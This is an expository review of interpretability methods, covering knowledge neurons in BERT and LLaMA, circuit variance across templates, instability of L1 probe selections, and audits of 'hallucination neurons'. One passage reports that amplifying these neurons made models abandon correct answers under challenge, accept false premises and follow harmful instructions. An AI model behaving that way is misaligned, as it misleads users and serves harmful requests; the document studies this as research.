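The required share started at 70%. For each relation, the researchers raised or lowered it by 5 points at a time until the average fact had between two and five neurons. They ended up with an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. The number is small because of this stopping rule, so it isn't a finding about BERT.

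In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated the search, keeping neurons shared by 70% of a fact's wordings. In BERT, the average ranged from 0.17 neurons per fact for one relation to 29 for another. In the relation with an average of 0.17, at least 83% of the facts had no such neuron. Getting between two and five neurons required a threshold of 52% to 96%, depending on the relation. In LLaMA-2 the threshold went as low as 36%, at which a neuron qualifies if it comes up for four of nine wordings.

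The stopping rule did not determine the results of the later tests, though. When Dai and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero, the probability of the correct answer fell by 29% on average, compared with 1.5% for neurons that the same procedure selected by activation alone. Two facts from the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts from different relations shared 0.09.

The neurons also responded to text from outside ParaRel. The researchers collected web pages for each fact and hid the answer. The average activation was 0.485 on texts that mentioned both halves of the fact (Ireland and Dublin, for example) and 0.019 on texts that mentioned only the first half. So the selected neurons are related to the facts. But the method can't show how well the wordings agree, because step 3 discards the neurons on which they disagree.

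### Paraphrases in three models

Chen and colleagues measured that disagreement on 27,610 ParaRel facts in GPT-2, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b. They scored neurons with integrated gradients and two variants of it. Their consistency score for a fact is the relaxed measure described earlier, the share of neurons that came up for more than one wording. They classed a fact as inconsistent if its score was below 0.1. They also used a cut-off set by Otsu's method, which picks the value that best splits the scores into two groups.

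| Model | Inconsistent by all three methods, cut-off 0.1 | Inconsistent by all three methods, Otsu's cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42% | 53% |
| LLaMA2-7b | 55% | 70% |
| LLaMA3-8b | 77% | 70% |

With the fixed cut-off, LLaMA3-8b looks much less consistent than LLaMA2-7b. With Otsu's cut-off, which was about 0.17 for LLaMA2-7b and 0.08 for LLaMA3-8b, the two look equally consistent. Many facts are inconsistent with either cut-off, and even those classed as consistent share few neurons across wordings. In LLaMA3-8b, facts above the fixed cut-off had an average score between 0.16 and 0.19, so more than 80% of their neurons came up for only one wording.

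Chen and colleagues also report *t*-statistics of up to 236 for the difference between the two groups of facts. These aren't evidence that two kinds of fact exist, because the researchers split the facts by the same score they then compared. Splitting 27,610 scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 at 0.5 would give a *t* of about 288.

Their erasure test is more informative. They set to zero the weights of either the neurons found for one wording or those found for any wording. In the table, the columns for the original and other wordings give the share of prompts the model no longer answered correctly. The next column gives the share of unrelated questions to which its answer stayed the same.

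| Model and facts | Neurons erased | Original wording | Other wordings | Unrelated questions | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, consistent | One wording | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 2% |
| GPT-2, inconsistent | One wording | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.97 | 6% |
| GPT-2, inconsistent | All wordings | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 202% |
| LLaMA3-8b, consistent | One wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
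| LLaMA3-8b, inconsistent | One wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| LLaMA3-8b, inconsistent | All wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

In LLaMA3-8b, the effect of erasing the neurons found with one wording carried over to the other wordings 30% of the time for consistent facts and 4% of the time for inconsistent ones. Erasing the neurons found with all the wordings raised the rate for inconsistent facts from 4% to 40%, but it also doubled the model's perplexity and changed its answers to half of the unrelated questions.

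Part of that damage may come from erasing more neurons, since wordings that point to different neurons produce a larger combined set. Erasing the same number of random neurons would show how large that part is. Chen and colleagues also measured perplexity on only five passages at a time, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

They conclude that, for inconsistent facts, neurons are tied to the query rather than the fact. They also suppressed or amplified neurons and measured how the answer's probability changed. Changing a query's own neurons had a large effect, while changing the neurons of its paraphrases had a much smaller one. The effect was especially small for neurons that all the paraphrases shared, but inconsistent facts have few such neurons by definition.

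Chen and colleagues also infer that the attention module selects which neurons express a fact for a given wording. When they suppressed the strongest attention scores for a query, the activations of that query's neurons fell, while those of its paraphrases' neurons barely changed.

### The same search on grammar

Niu and colleagues had already questioned whether these neurons store facts. They ran the same search on grammar, using sentence pairs such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". In BERT, they found two neurons, one for the singular "this" and "that" and one for the plural "these" and "those". The search found the plural neuron for every combination of a plural determiner and a noun.

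When Niu and colleagues switched the plural neuron off, the probability of other plural words such as "both" and "several" also fell, although the search had not included them. So did the probability of "scattered", which is not a plural word ("scattered rioting" is correct English) but usually appears with plural nouns. They therefore argue that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, and that knowledge neurons do the same for facts.

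They also found that switching off the neurons rarely changed the model's choice, flipping at most 5.2% of its grammatical predictions. For facts, they cite earlier tests in which edits based on knowledge neurons succeeded between 2% and 48% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset.

The same search also finds grammar neurons, which means it can't distinguish a stored fact from a habit of word choice. Every paraphrase of "The capital of Ireland is Dublin" contains the same two names, so neurons that respond to those words would look the same as neurons that store the fact. This does not prove that the fact neurons are spurious.

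### What a defender can reply

A low consistency score doesn't contradict what Dai and colleagues claimed. Suppose a fact has nine wordings, and five neurons each come up for any given wording with probability 0.8. Each wording also brings in 20 neurons that no other wording does. The combined set has 185 neurons, of which only five come up more than once, so the score is 5/185, or about 0.03. That is about the average for the inconsistent facts. Yet each of the five has a 74% chance of coming up for at least seven wordings, so the 70% rule would keep about four of them.

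In this example, the fact would pass the cut-off of 0.1 only if each wording added fewer than five neurons of its own. The score therefore depends heavily on how strict the threshold for a single prompt is. Chen and colleagues varied the consistency cut-off from 0.04 to 0.80 and found inconsistent facts at every value. That test does not answer the objection, because changing the cut-off does not change how many neurons each wording adds.

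The erasure result is harder to explain with shared neurons. If five shared neurons carried the fact, erasing the neurons found with one wording would remove about four of them and should affect the other wordings too. For inconsistent facts, erasure hardly affected the other wordings.

However, another result from Chen and colleagues suggests that some neurons do matter for several wordings. They ranked neurons by a score that rewards consistency:

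score = 0.7 × mean over the wordings − 0.3 × standard deviation over the wordings

For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, the effect of erasing the neurons this score selected carried over to 30% of the other wordings, compared with 4% before. The erasure raised perplexity by only 9%.

A measure without any threshold also gives a milder picture. Niu and colleagues take the attribution scores of all neurons for each of *n* prompts, scale each prompt's list of scores to length 1, and put the lists side by side in a matrix. If σ is the matrix's largest singular value:

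similarity = (σ² − 1) / (*n* − 1)

The measure is 1 if all the lists are proportional and 0 if no two have anything in common. If every pair of lists has the same cosine similarity, the measure equals that similarity. For LLaMA-2, the median over the 34 relations was 0.44, but the facts Chen and colleagues tested on the 7B version had an average consistency score of only about 0.11. The strongest neurons may therefore agree across prompts more than the many weaker ones do. A few neurons that score highly on every prompt, regardless of content, would also raise the similarity, so it should be compared with the similarity across prompts about unrelated facts.

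### One BERT neuron in four datasets

Changing the source of the text can matter as much as changing the wording. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, other Wikipedia text, and online novels. They then read the ten sentences from each source that most activated a given neuron.

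The sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer followed a different pattern in each source. Those from Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia passages began with a date and described an event, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who used only one source would have found a clear pattern and missed the others, even with all 164,246 Quora sentences.

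To check how common this is, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both saw a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets that most activated a neuron, but in only 4 of 29 random sets, a large difference despite the small sample. The patterns usually changed with the source, and neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources.

Random mixtures of neurons showed patterns just as well as single neurons did, in 27 of 33 sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to BERT giving similar sentences similar activations, so that the most extreme sentences in almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Sentences from each source also occupy their own region, distinct enough that a simple classifier could usually tell which source a sentence came from. The most extreme sentences in two sources therefore come from different clusters,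 and the properties they share differ between sources.

The researchers also checked whether a word becomes steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rises. They found such a trend for 27% of neuron-word pairs in the novels and 23% in the Wikipedia passages. Only 5.9% of pairs had a trend in the same direction in both sources. That is about twice the 3.1% expected by chance, so some neurons track the same thing in both, but most of the trends hold in only one.

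### Different templates, different circuits

Work on circuits, which are sets of connections between a model's attention heads and MLP modules, has separated the effect of new inputs from the effect of new wording. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) drew four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task from a pool of about 10,000, searched for a circuit in each sample, and compared the circuits with the Jaccard index. With an improved way of scoring connections, the four circuits agreed with each other at least as well as they did with the standard method, and often better.

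Even with better scoring, different templates led to different circuits. Wu and colleagues identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts, in which GPT-2 small has to choose between singular and plural verbs. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but had almost nothing in common across groups. Circuits also depended on the template in two other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

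A study that drew all its templates from one group would have found a stable circuit and no sign of another. Because people can phrase a task in endless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for it. They also describe a circuit, taken from one prompt, that was meant to encourage plural verbs but made the model favour singular verbs on another.

They then tested whether models trained to have few non-zero weights use one circuit for all templates. The overlap between templates rose as the weights became sparser, but the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks rose by a comparable amount. The rise may therefore mean only that sparse models reuse the same parts for everything, not that the templates share a circuit.

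### Different circuits, same computation

Two circuits with few connections in common may still do the same job. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some filler, and then A B C, and has to continue with D. They varied only how common the tokens are in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits, one for each combination of five conditions (four frequency bands and a mixed control), five Pythia models and three repeats.

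The circuits differed between frequency bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. Repeated searches within the same band also gave different circuits. But when Makou and colleagues ran each circuit on every band, connections found in only one band helped on the others too. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers conclude that each search finds one of many equivalent circuits.

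To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from memory, depending on a cue. In the six models where the rules relied on separate parts, the tests found the difference. On the copying task, the tests could reliably detect advantages of about 1 to 3 percentage points in accuracy, so they could have missed smaller specialised effects.

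This does not contradict the findings on templates, because changing token frequency is much milder than changing the wording. Franco and colleagues also found families of circuits for different templates, but Makou and colleagues point out that Franco's team did not test whether a circuit from one family works on another. It is therefore still unsettled whether circuits for different templates share one mechanism.

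The result also depends on the test. Makou and colleagues tested whether a circuit is enough for the task by disabling everything else, while Chen and colleagues erased neurons to test whether the model needs them. If a model has several interchangeable sets of neurons, erasing one may do little, even though each set would be enough on its own. A researcher who finds different neurons for two wordings should therefore run both tests.

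### Neuron groups that recur across prompts

Both tests appear in a much larger search that did not start from an attribute. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, half of them from educational web pages and a quarter each from Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each prompt, they kept the five neurons per layer with the most influence on the predicted next token. They linked neurons that appeared together much more often than their individual frequencies would predict, then used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into communities.

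They then tested the communities on another ten million prompts. They measured changes in the model's predictions with the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions and grows as they differ. A community passes on a prompt if, in some set of its layers:

- Removing the community changes the prediction substantially (a divergence of at least 0.7).
- Removing nearly all the MLP neurons in those layers also does so, which shows that the layers matter.
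- Keeping the community and removing the other MLP neurons in those layers barely changes the prediction (a divergence of at most 0.2). The researchers also kept a few neurons that are influential on a large share of prompts.

One community of six neurons in six layers makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Removing almost all of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers, but keeping the six and four of the generally influential neurons, gave 0.053. Removing any one of the six did almost no damage, so a search that tests neurons one at a time would probably have missed them.

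At least one community passed on 10.3% of the test prompts when it had to account for the contribution of at least one layer. The share falls to 8.7% for at least four layers and 3.3% for at least twelve. Shilov and colleagues note that the remaining prompts may involve computations that don't depend on small groups of neurons, or groups that the search missed.

These results are good evidence that some groups of neurons do the same job across many sentences. But Shilov and colleagues' 13 example communities concern grammar, formatting, copying, arithmetic and set phrases. None stores a fact such as a capital city, so they don't settle the dispute over knowledge neurons. The test prompts also came from the same mixture of sources as the search prompts, so the 10.3% could be different on, say, conversations or legal documents.

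### How to sample wordings and sources

If the neurons found depend on the template, the number of templates limits what a researcher can learn, however many prompts there are. If prompts from the same template have an intraclass correlation of 0.5, a thousand prompts from 10 templates provide about as much information as 20 independent prompts, and a thousand from 100 templates about as much as 180.

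The same limit applies to a neuron that comes up for every template tested. If the true share of templates that select it is *f*, the chance that all *k* templates in a sample do so is *f*^*k*. Setting this to 5% gives a lower bound on the share, with 95% confidence:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/*k*)

| Templates tested, all selecting the neuron | Share of all templates that select it is at least |
|---|---|
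| 5 | 55% |
| 9 | 72% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

The bound assumes that the templates are a random sample of the wordings that matter. Templates that a few people wrote for one study are usually more alike than a random sample would be, so the true share may be lower.

Researchers should report agreement within templates and between them separately. A simple way is to split the prompts of each template into two halves and run the search on every half. Two halves of the same template show how much the selection changes with new inputs alone, and halves of two different templates show how much more it changes with the wording. All the searches use the same number of prompts, so sample size can't explain the difference. A third comparison, with halves that belong to an unrelated attribute, serves as the baseline. The values in this table are invented:

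| Within a template | Between templates | Between attributes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | The neurons track the attribute in all the wordings |
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | The neurons depend on the template |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | Each half has too few prompts |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | The neurons respond to almost everything |

More prompts of the same kind would help only in the third row. In the second row, the next step is to test whether the neurons found with one template are enough to perform the task with another, since different sets of neurons can do the same job.

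The same comparison works for sources of text, with halves of Wikipedia, novels and web questions in place of templates. Researchers should also hold out some templates and at least one source from the search. If a neuron passes only on the source used to find it, the claim should name that source. This evidence supports only the claim that neuron 221 tracks questions about songs among Quora questions.

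## When correlated neurons make the selection unstable

Two searches that use the same questions and plenty of inputs can still return different neurons. Many neurons carry nearly the same information, so a probe that needs only a few can select many different sets and predict about equally well with each.

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, looked for neurons that predict whether a language model will get a medical question wrong, using about 21,000 questions for each of four models. They measured each neuron in two ways: by its raw gate value and by the size of its contribution relative to its module's output. For every model, the best probes on the two measures had AUROCs within 0.006 of each other, but the two lists of the 50 best neurons shared only one to four neurons.

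### Two neurons with the same signal

A probe multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight and adds up the results. If two neurons always have the same activation, the prediction depends only on the sum of their weights. Suppose the best sum is 0.6. The L1 penalty adds up the sizes of the weights, and the L2 penalty adds up their squares:

| Weights | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
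| 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |

The L1 penalty is the same however the weight is split between the two neurons, so the data give no reason to prefer one over the other. The L2 penalty is smallest when the weight is split equally.

Real neurons are rarely exact copies, and small differences between them decide which one an L1 probe keeps. The rule is simplest for a probe that fits the labels by least squares, with all activations on the same scale. Let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the two neurons' correlations with the label, *r* their correlation with each other, and λ the strength of the penalty. If all the correlations are positive and *c*₁ is larger than λ, the probe drops neuron 2 when:

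*c*₂ ≤ *r* × *c*₁ + λ × (1 − *r*)

With *r* = 0.98, λ = 0.3 and *c*₁ = 0.60, the right-hand side is 0.594. A second neuron with a correlation of 0.59 therefore gets no weight at all. If another sample happens to reverse the two correlations, the probe keeps the other neuron instead:

| | L1 weights | L2 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 (*c*₁ = 0.60, *c*₂ = 0.59) | 0.30 and 0 | 0.28 and 0.25 |
| Sample 2 (*c*₁ = 0.59, *c*₂ = 0.60) | 0 and 0.30 | 0.25 and 0.28 |

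Suppose both neurons have a true correlation of 0.60 with the label. With 100 inputs, their measured correlations typically differ by about 0.016, so the L1 probe drops one of them about 70% of the time, with either equally likely to be dropped. With 10,000 inputs, it almost always keeps both. The number of inputs needed to keep both reliably is proportional to 1/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the correlation between the two neurons, so a pair with *r* = 0.998 needs ten times as many inputs as a pair with *r* = 0.98.

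Statisticians have long known about this instability. *Dual Lasso Selector* (2017) describes the L1 choice among strongly correlated variables as random. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008) explains that penalties like L2 give correlated variables similar weights, a "grouping effect" that L1 lacks.

### The original claim about hallucination neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's feed-forward neurons are enough to predict when it is hallucinating (giving a plausible but false answer). They asked each model the same trivia questions ten times and kept 1,000 that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly, leaving out those where it admitted not knowing.

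Gao and colleagues measured each neuron's contribution as the length of the vector it adds, divided by the length of the module's whole output. They averaged this over the tokens that state the answer and, separately, over the rest of the response. They then trained an L1 probe to distinguish the answer tokens of false responses from everything else, kept the neurons with positive weights, and called them H-neurons.

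In Gemma 3 4B, about 35 of the 348,160 neurons qualified. A probe on these neurons classified 76.9% of new trivia answers correctly, compared with 62.0% for a probe on the same number of random neurons. Without retraining, it correctly classified 71.0% of answers to biomedical questions (56.0% for random neurons) and 70.7% of answers to questions from web searches (59.7%). Across six models, the selected neurons did better than random ones in every test except Llama-3.1-8B on questions about things that don't exist, where they scored 43.1% and random neurons 50.6%.

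Gao and colleagues also multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, trust misleading text, abandon correct answers when challenged and follow harmful instructions. They concluded that the neurons promote compliance in general. The main scaling experiments had no random neurons for comparison, so they don't show how much of the change was specific to H-neurons.

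### The same predictions from different neurons

Cavus and colleagues tested this claim on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family. They took 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and NQ-Open (web searches), sampled ten answers to every question, and kept only the questions the model always got right or always got wrong.

Detection held up in both models. MedGemma's AUROCs were 0.74 for trivia, 0.96 for biomedical questions and 0.61 for web searches, each slightly below Gemma's. Cavus and colleagues call the trivia and biomedical results stronger than the original ones, but they compare an AUROC minus 0.5 with a gap in accuracy over random neurons. They also attribute the original figures to a different model family, although the figures match Gao and colleagues' results for Gemma 3 4B.

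Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones, allows a closer comparison. The audit's probe for trivia reached 71% on trivia, 78% on biomedical questions and 65% on web searches. The original probe reached 77%, 71% and 71%. So the audit roughly replicated the prediction, with 9 neurons instead of about 35.

The selected neurons were less reproducible:

| Gemma 3 4B | Trivia | Biomedical | Web searches |
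|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons selected | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Of these, neurons with a close correlate outside the set | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Average Jaccard index across five bootstrap fits | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a close correlate, meaning a neuron outside the set whose correlation with the selected one is above 0.7 in absolute value. The trivia column comes from a repeat run, which selected ten neurons instead of nine. A Jaccard index of 0.47 between two sets of ten means they share six or seven neurons.

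The trivia and biomedical question sets shared four selected neurons, the trivia and web-search sets shared one, and the biomedical and web-search sets shared none. Yet the probe trained on the web-search set had an AUROC of 0.81 on biomedical questions, so its neurons carried information about biomedical mistakes even though the search on biomedical questions had selected none of them. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 was selected for both trivia and biomedical questions in Gemma, and again for biomedical questions in MedGemma.

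Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, measured similar stability in five other models. They trained 60 L1 probes, covering six kinds of question with and without step-by-step reasoning, and retrained each with five random seeds. The average Jaccard index was 0.47. They take this as confirmation that the neurons reflect a real signal, whereas Cavus and colleagues treat any value below 0.7 as a warning. Both readings are defensible, because chance can't explain an index of 0.47, but about a third of the neurons still change from one fit to the next.

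Vaddi and Vaddi's probes transferred much worse than the audit's. Their average AUROC was 0.78 on the kind of question used for training and 0.56 on the other kinds. The questions in their study ranged from trivia to moral judgements, the sentiment of financial news and flaws in computer code, so a "hallucination" was sometimes just a wrong choice between two labels. All three of the audit's sets consist of factual questions.

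### What switching the neurons off showed

Cavus and colleagues also changed the selected neurons' activations and measured how many of 500 questions the model answered correctly, averaged over five random seeds:

| | Gemma, trivia | MedGemma, biomedical |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| Selected neurons switched off | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
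| Random neurons from the same layers | 48.2% | 50.4% |

They conclude that the selected neurons have a causal effect that random neurons don't reproduce. But their significance test only compares the model with and without the selected neurons, not the random ones. They also don't specify how they scaled the random neurons. If they switched them off, as the comparison implies, then Gemma's trivia accuracy fell by 1.4 points without the random neurons and by 2.4 points without the selected ones, a difference of five questions out of 500. On MedGemma, scaling the random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the 0.9-point fall from the selected neurons. Without knowing how much the results vary across random sets, nobody can tell whether either result is unusual.

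Switching the neurons off lowered accuracy, which also fits poorly with the name "hallucination neurons". If they caused false answers, accuracy should have risen. One possible explanation, consistent with the theory of Gao and colleagues, is that a less compliant model might refuse more often, and the audit counts refusals as wrong. Counting refusals separately would test this. Cavus and colleagues didn't check whether the intervention damaged the model's general abilities either, and they call that check the most important follow-up.

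Vankadaru and colleagues compared selected and random neurons across four models and four medical question sets. Intervening on selected neurons changed the output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.0002 to 0.0096. After correction for multiple tests, targeted steering did no better than the controls in any of the 16 combinations, and stronger interventions didn't make the answers more accurate. Some of the test sets contained fewer than 50 wrong answers, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

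Together, these experiments are weak evidence that the selected neurons have a special influence on whether answers are true. The evidence that they predict false answers is much stronger.

### How far to trust the audit

The audit's measurements are rough. Five bootstrap fits give only ten pairs of sets, and the pairs overlap because each fit appears in four of them. The sets are also so small that another five fits could easily give a quite different average for web searches than 0.45.

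The cut-offs are conventions as well, which Cavus and colleagues call "empirical guidelines". Two neurons that correlate at 0.7 are far from interchangeable. In the example with 100 inputs and two equally good neurons, the L1 probe drops one of them about 13% of the time at a correlation of 0.7, compared with 70% at 0.98. Each selected neuron's strongest correlation with another neuron ranged from 0.61 to 0.97, so some had a near-duplicate and others had no close match.

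The audit also lacks a baseline for these correlations. Dividing every contribution by the length of the same module's output makes neurons in that module rise and fall together. If two unrelated neurons and the module's output all vary by the same percentage, the shared denominator alone produces a correlation of about 0.5. A large share of all neurons might therefore have a partner above 0.7. Having such a partner would then be less unusual, but the selected neurons still wouldn't be unique. Replacing each selected neuron with its partner and retraining the probe would test whether the partner is a substitute.

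The L1 and L2 selections overlap by at most a quarter, but this adds little to the evidence from correlations, because an L2 probe splits weight among near-copies of a neuron and so ranks each copy lower. For example, if ten near-copies carry a total weight of 1, an L2 probe gives each about 0.1, and all ten rank below a lone neuron with a weight of 0.2.

The labels also differ, because Gao and colleagues excluded questions the model declined to answer, while the audit counts refusals as wrong. Some of the audit's neurons may therefore track refusing rather than making things up. The audit also used a fixed penalty, whereas Gao and colleagues chose theirs partly by how well the model still answered trivia questions with the neurons suppressed. These differences could explain some of the gap between 9 neurons and 35, and they limit what the audit can show about the original list. The finding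 that the audit's own selections change from fit to fit doesn't depend on them.

### Selected neurons against random sets

A probe on a few selected neurons usually does better than one on a few random neurons. Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, tested how long this advantage lasts as the sets grow. They scored neurons at the last token of the prompt by how much their average contribution differed between questions the model then answered truthfully and those it answered falsely. They selected neurons on one collection of facts, then trained probes on them for TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, which contains questions about common misconceptions.

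For each size from 4 to 256 neurons, they drew 250 random sets, each matching the selected set's number of neurons in every layer. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average at every size in all three models, but their advantage shrank as the sets grew. On TruthfulQA, the advantage lasted up to 64 neurons in Mistral and 128 in Llama, and never appeared in Qwen.

With thousands of neurons, the advantage disappeared. In a separate test on the collection used for selection, the selected neurons had average AUROCs of 0.825, 0.738 and 0.753 in the three models, compared with 0.829, 0.753 and 0.768 for random neurons drawn from all layers. The lowest-ranked neurons scored 0.51 to 0.52, so the ranking did contain information.

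A simple model shows why random sets catch up. Suppose every neuron is a noisy copy of one shared signal, and any two neurons in a set correlate at ρ. The average of *k* neurons then has this correlation with the signal:

correlation with the signal = √(*k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ))

| Neurons in the set | Selected neurons (ρ = 0.3) | Random neurons (ρ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
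| 64 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Averaging removes noise from weak neurons as well as strong ones, so 256 weak neurons are nearly as good as 256 strong ones. A random set can do better than the top-ranked neurons if the top-ranked ones are redundant. A search that scores neurons one at a time tends to select whole groups of near-copies, while an L1 probe tends to keep one neuron from each group.

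Vankadaru and colleagues found the same pattern within single layers. Selected neurons clearly outperformed random ones only in sets of fewer than about 50, and random sets caught up at around 300. In the medical model BioMistral, 500 random neurons had an AUROC of 0.807, compared with 0.769 for the whole layer. This means that the information is spread over many neurons, although a good selection can still make a detector small.

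### Sampling noise and sensitivity to method

Changing the inputs or the method can change the selection, but only the variation caused by the inputs shrinks as the dataset grows. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured both effects separately for circuits. They scored each connection by replacing its activation with the value it has on an altered prompt and measuring how the model's output changed. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three simple language tasks.

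To measure sampling noise, they searched for a circuit in each of 100 bootstrap copies of each dataset. The average Jaccard index between circuits was 0.56, compared with 0.79 when they generated new datasets and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. The 0.80 may overstate the consistency, because they didn't paraphrase the prompts for subject–verb agreement, the task where Wu and colleagues found nearly separate circuits for different templates.

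To measure sensitivity to method, they kept the data fixed and varied the search settings. In the instruction-tuned Llama, they ran seven configurations on a task in which the model must name a year later than the one in the prompt. A circuit's Jaccard index with the most typical circuit fell as low as 0.09. Yet six of the seven circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts, so they matched it about equally well despite having different connections. In another task the overlap fell to 0.07, but every circuit disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so none of them was a good explanation.

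Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 bootstrap resamples and suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. None of the audit's sets of hallucination neurons would meet that standard. Méloux and colleagues also caution that instability doesn't prove there is no unique answer, because some of it may be noise that more data or a better approximation would remove.

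### When no amount of data can decide

Sometimes the data really can't single out one answer. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many common questions about neural networks are of this kind. It gives an example with two internal units, A and B. Each copies an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The table compares the network with three explanations of it:

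| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0, with A forced to 1 | Input 0, with B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A matters | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only B matters | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both matter | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The explanations "only A matters", "only B matters" and "both matter" all fit ordinary inputs perfectly, so more of these inputs would not separate them. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because "only A" and "only B" are equally simple. An L1 probe likewise selects arbitrarily between two identical neurons. Forcing one unit to a chosen value rules out both simple explanations and leaves "both matter".

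Switching off one unit at a time would be misleading here. The output remains when only A or only B is off, so a researcher might conclude that neither matters. Their role becomes visible only when both are off, as with the six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found for words after "an".

The right intervention is obvious in a network with two units. In a large model, redundant parts may compensate for each other only on some inputs, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish them. Until they find an intervention that does, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit.

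New inputs can sometimes separate neurons that merely correlate. Two neurons that activate almost identically on trivia questions may differ on legal or medical ones, and the researcher can then see which one still tracks the attribute.

### What to report instead

If neurons come in interchangeable groups, it is better to report the groups than the individual neurons. Suppose an attribute involves ten groups of five near-identical neurons, and each fit of an L1 probe keeps one random neuron from each group. Each neuron is then selected in only 20% of fits, and two fits share two of their ten neurons on average, for a Jaccard index of about 0.11. Stability selection with a threshold of 60% or more would discard all 50 neurons, even though every fit selects the same ten groups.

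A researcher can form the groups without using the labels, by linking neurons whose activations correlate above a threshold such as 0.9. The threshold is a judgement call, so it makes sense to repeat the count with a stricter and a looser one. The report can then list each group, how often the fits selected any of its members, and how often they selected each individual neuron. Naming an individual neuron is much better justified if 95% of fits select it and none select the others in its group.

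Other methods keep correlated neurons together during the search. The elastic net combines the L1 and L2 penalties, and *lassopack* (2019) explains that it keeps or drops correlated variables together. It also pulls their weights towards each other, which *Random lasso* (2011) notes is a drawback when two correlated variables have opposite effects. The latter paper describes an alternative that runs the L1 search on many resampled datasets and pools the selected variables, since different samples tend to select different members of a correlated group.

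Random controls should match the selected neurons in number and layer, and preferably in average contribution, because switching off nearly inactive neurons has little effect, whatever attribute they respond to. One random set is not enough. With 250 sets, the researcher can count how many do at least as well as the selected set and calculate a *p*-value in the same way as for shuffled labels. The smallest possible value is then 1/251, or about 0.004. The researcher can use the same random sets for both detection and interventions.

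Comparing the selected neurons with matched random neurons tests whether the selection is better than an arbitrary one. Testing whether the individual neurons matter requires controls from the same groups of correlated neurons. For future work, Cavus and colleagues propose replacing each selected neuron with a random neuron that correlates closely with it, then repeating the detection test and the intervention. If the replacements do equally well, the evidence supports a claim about the groups but not about the particular neurons selected.
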